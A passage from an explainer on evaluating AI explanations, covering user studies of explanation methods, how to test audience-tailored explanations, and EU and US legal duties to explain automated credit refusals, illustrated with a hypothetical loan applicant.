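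Sufficient reasons can't use clustering, which limits what a reader can learn from them. Consider an approved applicant who has a high income and a clean record but no guarantor. Her only sufficient reason is {I=1, D=1}. A trainee officer who reads it may infer that a clean record is essential. A clustered explanation would say "a high income, and either a clean record or a guarantor", which would let the trainee work out other cases.

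Removal is closer to what a sufficient reason already does, but Saribatur and colleagues removed any detail that never changed the outcome among the specimens in the experiment, even if the rule used it. If a trainee saw only applicants with high incomes, this method would drop income from the explanations, and the trainee would not know how to judge an applicant with a low income. The experiment could not reveal this problem because its test used specimens from the same set.

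There is somewhat more evidence on how people use SHAP. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), groups of 20 people predicted how a change to an input would affect a model's output, which is essentially the applicant's question. Across 15 cases, people who had SHAP scores were right 41% of the time, with a margin of about six points. People did better with LIME, a tool that imitates the model around one case with a much simpler model. SHAP's weaker result fits what its scores mean, since a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output. These results don't show how sufficient reasons would have done, and {I=0} might do no better on this question, because people could wrongly conclude from it that a higher income is enough.

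### High ratings and wrong answers

Social-science theories of explanation differ in their advice. One recommends contrasting what happened with what might have happened, another recommends picking causes that are unusual, recent and within the person's control, and a third recommends leaving out whatever the person already knows. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) turned such theories into instructions for a language model, which then explained predictions about whether students would pass an online course. They showed the output to 114 university students and told them it was about their own performance, although the data came from earlier courses.

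The students chose one of the theory-based explanations over the plain output of the underlying tools 89.5% of the time. Random picking would have given 75%, because each choice offered three theory-based explanations and one plain one, but the preference was still clear. The students also rated the contrastive explanations as more useful, with an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for the plain ones.

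Ratings did not differ significantly between theories. The theories may be equally good, or the students may have liked getting clearly written messages from a language model, whichever theory it followed. Testing an equally fluent version that follows no theory would help to distinguish these explanations.

Swamy and colleagues also report that the explanations could raise performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the underlying tool. They asked each student to pick an action for the following week, such as studying more regularly, then increased the matching features in the input to a model that predicts success. They did not measure any student's actual results. The lender could similarly ask applicants what they would do next, change their input to match, and run it through its model. That would be a fair test of whether applicants chose the right changes, but it wouldn't show whether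 they could carry them out.

A reinforcement-learning experiment shows that ratings can be very misleading. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four programs to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They gave 100 people explanations of what a program was doing and asked which goal it had. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

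| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | Correct when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 60.3% |
| Rewards the program expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 | 35.5% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 | 20.8% |
| Heat map of what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 | 24.4% |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but they did little better than chance with it. When they were very confident about the description, they were right only 10 times out of 48. They rated the expected rewards lowest but did second best with them.

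People who watched the video, at least, were more often right when they were confident, but nobody could have known this in advance without an objective test. The second-place result came from one easily recognised goal. Only the program whose goal was to lose a life predicted negative rewards, so people could identify it from a minus sign. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. Towers and colleagues asked only four questions per explanation and say they should have added checks on whether people were still paying attention.

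A description of the next action is true and readable but useless for answering the question. "Your income is too low" has the same fault when an applicant asks how to get a loan, though the applicant might well rate it highly.

### Tests of personalised explanations

Nimmo and colleagues doubted that personalising explanations was worth pursuing very far, although it should help if audiences differ in what they need. They asked in their subtitle whether personalisation was a "rabbit hole", and they checked whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits were related to how much people used, understood and trusted the comment-flagging program. Only age and openness to new ideas were related to tested understanding, with older people and people more open to new ideas scoring lower. Each additional ten years of age was associated with a score about 0.6 points lower on a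 15-point test.

The finding is a reason not to sort readers by personality. But it can't settle whether different readers should get different explanations, because everyone in the experiment got the same kind. Older people may have scored lower because highlighted words suit them badly, or because they would find any explanation of the program harder. The lack of a link with experience is also weak evidence, since Nimmo and colleagues had few experienced participants. They also didn't test what matters most in the lender's case, which is what a person wants to do with the answer.

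A later experiment, reported in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), did personalise the explanations. It used a program that teaches students an algorithm and gives them hints. Students could click to see why they had received a hint, but those who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thought seldom made good use of the explanations. For these students, the new version opened the first page of the explanation automatically and asked them to reconsider if they closed it within 27 seconds.

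Twenty students used this version and sixteen used the old one. The first group made an average of 70% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it, and the second group made 20%. The first group also felt that they understood the hints better. They tended to rate the explanations as more confusing and more distracting, though these differences were not significant. A designer who relied on those two ratings might have kept the old version.

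The difference in learning was nearly three standard deviations, which is enormous for a change to a pop-up window, so the study needs repeating with more students. All the participants had the traits the new version was designed for, so opening the explanation automatically might be a better design for all students, whatever their traits.

An earlier study of the same program, *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), gives some reason to think that it would not. Bahel and colleagues report that less conscientious students learned more with explanations than without them, while highly conscientious students learned more without. They suggest discouraging some users from opening the explanations. The audience claim predicts this kind of reversal, although the finding concerns whether to explain, not which explanation to give.

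Other results point in the same direction but are weaker:

- Experienced video-game players working with an AI partner averaged 125 points without explanations and 114 with them, according to *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026). The difference was not significant (p = .136), and there was no group of beginners for comparison.
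- In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated the same explanations higher than experts did, but only marginally (p = .082). The experts were more critical about missing detail.
- Adding a language model's text to charts and heat maps raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points out of 5 in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), and people who had seen fewer such charts before gained more. The text helped on average with all seven types of chart, though, so this is no reason to withhold it from anyone.
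- Bahel and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and others that showed two levels of detail to patients with a speech impairment and to their clinicians. The patients preferred less detail and the clinicians more.

The last of these compared two explanations across two audiences, as a test of the audience claim should. But it measured preferences, and the hint experiment shows that people may learn more from an explanation they like less.

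### How to test the audience claim

To test the claim that the best explanation for one audience is not the best for another, we need at least two audiences and two explanations, and we need to give each explanation to a random half of each audience. We can then check whether the benefit of one explanation over the other depends on the audience, which statisticians call an interaction.

For the refused loan, one explanation could list the smallest sets of changes that would bring approval, and the other could list the sufficient reasons for the refusal. Applicants have to choose their next steps, while loan officers have to say whether the loan would still be refused if a particular entry were corrected. The table uses invented figures to show three possible results, as percentages of correct choices.

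| Invented result | Applicants: changes | Applicants: reasons | Officers: changes | Officers: reasons | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports tailoring | 80 | 55 | 60 | 75 | (80 − 55) − (60 − 75) = 40 |
| One form is best for everyone | 80 | 60 | 75 | 55 | (80 − 60) − (75 − 55) = 0 |
| One form is best, but applicants gain more from it | 80 | 50 | 75 | 65 | (80 − 50) − (75 − 65) = 20 |

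In the top row, the lender should write separate texts, because sending either one to everybody would leave one audience worse off. In the middle row, officers are a little less accurate than applicants overall, but both do better with the list of changes. The bottom row has an interaction, but the list of changes is still better for both audiences, so one text is enough. An interaction is evidence for tailoring only if it is a reversal, in which the better text for applicants is the worse one for officers.

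Very few experiments could produce any of these tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and hypothesizes that differences in expertise account for many of the field's inconsistent results. That is plausible, but comparing separate studies can't confirm it, because they also differ in their tasks and models.

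The same problem can arise within one paper. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that list the features a model has recognised, such as a plaque on the skin. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions, and 104 lay people played blackjack. The explanations led people to agree with the model more but did not significantly improve accuracy. Because the two groups did different tasks, no difference between them could be attributed to expertise.

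The loan experiment has a milder version of this difficulty, since applicants and officers have different tasks. One remedy is to recruit people who are neither, give them all the same background information, and randomly assign half to try to get a loan and half to review files. A reversal between the groups would then have to come from their different purposes. The lender would still need to test some real officers, because this experiment would not show how they behave.

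Both texts must also be true, rest on the same analysis of the model, and differ enough to matter. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) asked people which kind of reader a tailored explanation was meant for. Their answers matched the intended profile 49.8% of the time in a construction example and 62.4% in a farming one. If an experiment used texts this hard to tell apart and found no interaction, the tailoring might just have been too slight. A group with no explanation is also useful, since the better of two texts may still be worse than none.

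Familiarity with the problem may matter more than a person's job. Palod and colleagues found that people who were familiar with a problem judged answers best when shown the model's reasoning or a summary of it, while people who felt unable to solve the problem did best with arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people and was split again by familiarity, so the finding is tentative. It is easy to follow up, because experimenters can ask about familiarity before showing the explanation.

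The greatest practical obstacle is recruiting enough people. Suppose each person makes one decision and about 70% of decisions are right. An experiment then needs about 165 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 20 percentage points at the usual significance level. Most groups in the experiments above had 15 to 25 people. A lender that refuses thousands of applications a year could test enough applicants by randomly sending each of them one of two true letters and counting how many later qualify. It will have far fewer officers, so each would have to judge many files.

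## Meeting a legal duty to explain a decision

Lenders in the European Union and the United States must already explain refusals, so they can't wait for experiments before writing to applicants. The laws don't require a set of facts that guarantees the output, but an explanation isn't enough just because it satisfies the reader. EU law comes closest to combining the two sides' ideas of a good explanation, since it requires an account of what really happened in a form that the person can understand and use to challenge the decision.

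### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

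The information she received also seemed to be wrong. It described her credit standing as very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not afford €10 a month.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had told CK enough. She went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert, who thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

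The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complicated. The Vienna court could, however, find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result.

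The Court reached this view by asking what the right is for. The GDPR lets people express their point of view about an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, so a letter that gave "employment stability" as the reason would fail however clear it was, but they don't specify how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues point out that legal duties in general establish that explanations ought to be faithful, but not how to tell whether a particular explanation is.

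The audience matters because an explanation must be intelligible. But according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), legal requirements typically concern an explanation's content and a reasonable level of clarity, and don't prescribe how to present it. This makes a clearer case for plain language than for a separate letter to each reader.

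The Court also distinguished the right to an explanation from the right to check whether personal data are correct, which comes from another part of the same article. Our applicant can therefore demand the income figure on file, whatever the lender says about its model.

### When the method is a secret

Dun & Bradstreet could not withhold an explanation simply by calling its method a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure protects other people's personal data. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access that would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

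Telling people how different data would have changed the result seems like a good compromise because it doesn't require disclosing the formula, though it can still reveal a simple one. The refused applicant's two contrastive explanations, {I, D} and {I, G}, together amount to the lender's whole rule. A few such statements would reveal very little about a model with hundreds of features.

### The new credit directive and the AI Act

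The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court has read this broadly, so a score can count as the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But the right might not apply if a loan officer really weighs each refusal. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

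The directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies from 20 November 2026. Directives take effect through national laws, which are sometimes passed late. Austria's Consumer Credit Act was due to start on the same day, according to *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a statement by the Handelsverband, the country's retail association. In early October, Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported that Spain had been given two months to adapt its rules.

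Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- a chance to express their own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

The consumer has to request these, but the lender must tell the consumer about a refusal without delay. If the lender used automated processing, it must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

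Another paragraph of the same article, which requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about income and to verify it appropriately, may help our applicant more. If the lender overlooked her freelance earnings, an error that no explanation of the model would reveal, she can object to the record itself.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and, in the affected person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

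The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue about whether the amendment postponed Article 86 too.

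The date probably matters little for consumer loans. Article 86 applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right, and Górski concludes that Article 18(8) therefore applies instead in credit scoring. Article 86 could still help someone the directive doesn't cover, such as a self-employed person who borrows for a business.

### American notices and the NIST principles

American law requires less information about the system and more directly requires reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state its specific, principal reasons. A reason such as "You did not reach our qualifying score" is too vague. The lender doesn't have to describe its model or tell the applicant what would have led to approval.

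In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars saying that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming that a model was too complex to explain. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remained, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A lender that can't identify its reasons therefore still can't meet the duty. Some states go further. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

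The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has published voluntary principles that treat accuracy and meaning as separate requirements for an explanation. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output, and its recipients should be able to understand it. A lender that wants one test for all its readers could start with these requirements, because doing well on one does not count toward the other.

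### Which loan explanation would pass?

No court has ruled on our applicant's letter, so the table gives likely answers. It assumes the lender states each explanation in plain words and sends nothing else.

| Text | {I=0}: her income is below the threshold | {D=0, G=0}: she has a default and no guarantor | A higher income and a guarantor would have brought approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | Probably not. It omits two of the three facts in the rule. | Probably not. It omits income. | The best of the three, because it says how different data would have changed the result. But it doesn't mention the default. |
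| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No. It says little about the logic and nothing about the risks. | No, for the same reasons. | Only partly. It shows an effect on the decision but not the risks. |
| AI Act, Article 86, if it applies | No. It gives one main element and doesn't mention the system's role. | No. It gives two elements and doesn't mention the system's role. | No. It doesn't mention the system's role or say what was on file. |
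| US refusal notice | Probably, if income was the only principal reason. | Doubtful. It omits the feature with the largest effect. | No. It gives advice and leaves her to infer the reasons. |
| NIST principles | Accurate, and meaningful to someone who asks what was enough for a refusal. | Accurate, and meaningful to an officer who doubts the income figure. | Accurate, and meaningful to someone who wants to reapply. |

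Under American law, the answer depends on what "principal" means. If a principal reason is one that is enough to cause the refusal, either sufficient reason qualifies. If it is the one with the most influence, income comes first. The lender can avoid the problem by listing all three facts, since the list is short.

Minimality, which logicians value, is a drawback under the European texts. A sufficient reason leaves out every fact that isn't needed to guarantee the decision, including facts the person may want to dispute. If our applicant is given only {I=0} and has her income corrected, the refusal will still stand, on grounds the letter omitted.

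*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which means looking for ways to change a decision assumed to be valid, from contestability, which starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. For recourse, the letter only needs to give {I, G}, but an applicant who wants to contest the refusal also needs {I, D}, because the default on file may belong to someone else.

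A longer letter could meet the European and American requirements together:

| Sentence | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A computer program assessed your application, and we relied on its result. | The system's role, for Article 86, and the notice of automated processing in the credit directive |
| It approves people whose recorded income is above our threshold and who have either no recorded default or a guarantor. | The logic, for the GDPR and Article 18(8) |
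| Our records show that your income is below the threshold, and that you have a default and no guarantor. | The data used, the main elements of the decision, and the reasons for an American notice |
| The program would have approved you with a higher income and a guarantor, or with a higher income and no default. | The effect of different data, as the Court suggested |
| It relies on our records, so a mistake in them can lead to a wrong decision. | The risks, for Article 18(8) |
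| You can ask for your file, tell us your side and have a member of staff review the decision. | The rights to see the data and contest the result |

This works because the rule fits in one sentence. With a large model, the lender would have to name the main data and criteria, then give a few changes that would have altered the result. The Court doesn't require the full algorithm, and contrastive explanations stayed short in the experiments on neural networks. But *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) casts doubt on whether better methods will eventually make explanations of single outputs from complex models satisfy laws such as the AI Act. If that doubt is justified, a lender may have to choose a simpler model to meet its duty.

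Other legal duties may call for different explanations. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European law, including the GDPR, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability. A company director who must decide whether to trust a model needs to know more about its general behaviour than a refused customer does.

### Do technical explanations deliver what the law promises?

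Górski uses the term "regulatory fiction" for cases where a lender complies with the law on paper but gives customers nothing to act on, either by sending them feature weights or by merely telling them that it used AI.

The argument depends on distinguishing how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. We ask judges for the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the verdict, not for an account of which neurons fired. A judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet the same standard by setting out the facts, the legal and contractual provisions, and the reasoning from them to a refusal of credit.

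Some evidence supports the complaint about technical explanations. Górski reports that lawyers shown texts with the influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of legal scholars' views and expectations of explanation methods, treats comprehensibility as a legal condition of a valid explanation, because people need to understand an explanation before they can exercise their rights.

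Górski is also right that a true account of a model can leave a decision unjustified. European guidelines on automated decisions ask companies to explain why they consider the data pertinent, and a solver can't provide that reason. Our lender can say that income bears on whether someone can repay, but it would have much more trouble defending a rule against surnames that begin with M.

But the criticism is too broad if it covers every technical explanation. Górski mainly criticizes formulas, weights and scores, and the Court has already held that a complex formula is not enough. A technical analysis can also produce a statement that the applicant can act on, such as "A higher income and a guarantor would have brought approval." Górski's survey of methods includes tools that recommend such actions. The paper also cites national rulings in support of a narrower right, such as an Amsterdam court's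 view that aggregate weights are enough, but those rulings are older than the judgment in CK's case.

The comparison with judges has another weakness. A judge's written reasons can support the verdict even if something else prompted it, and a higher court can test them. If a lender could do the same, it could refuse someone because of a feature it would rather not mention, then defend the refusal with a respectable argument about affordability. The GDPR explanation has to describe what the company actually applied, so the lender needs a faithful account of the model before it defends the rule that account describes.

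Górski proposes that language models might write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. Language models have already produced explanations that wrongly presented facts in a person's favour as counting against that person. The logical rules would help only if they described the lender's model correctly, and someone would still have to check each finished letter against that model.
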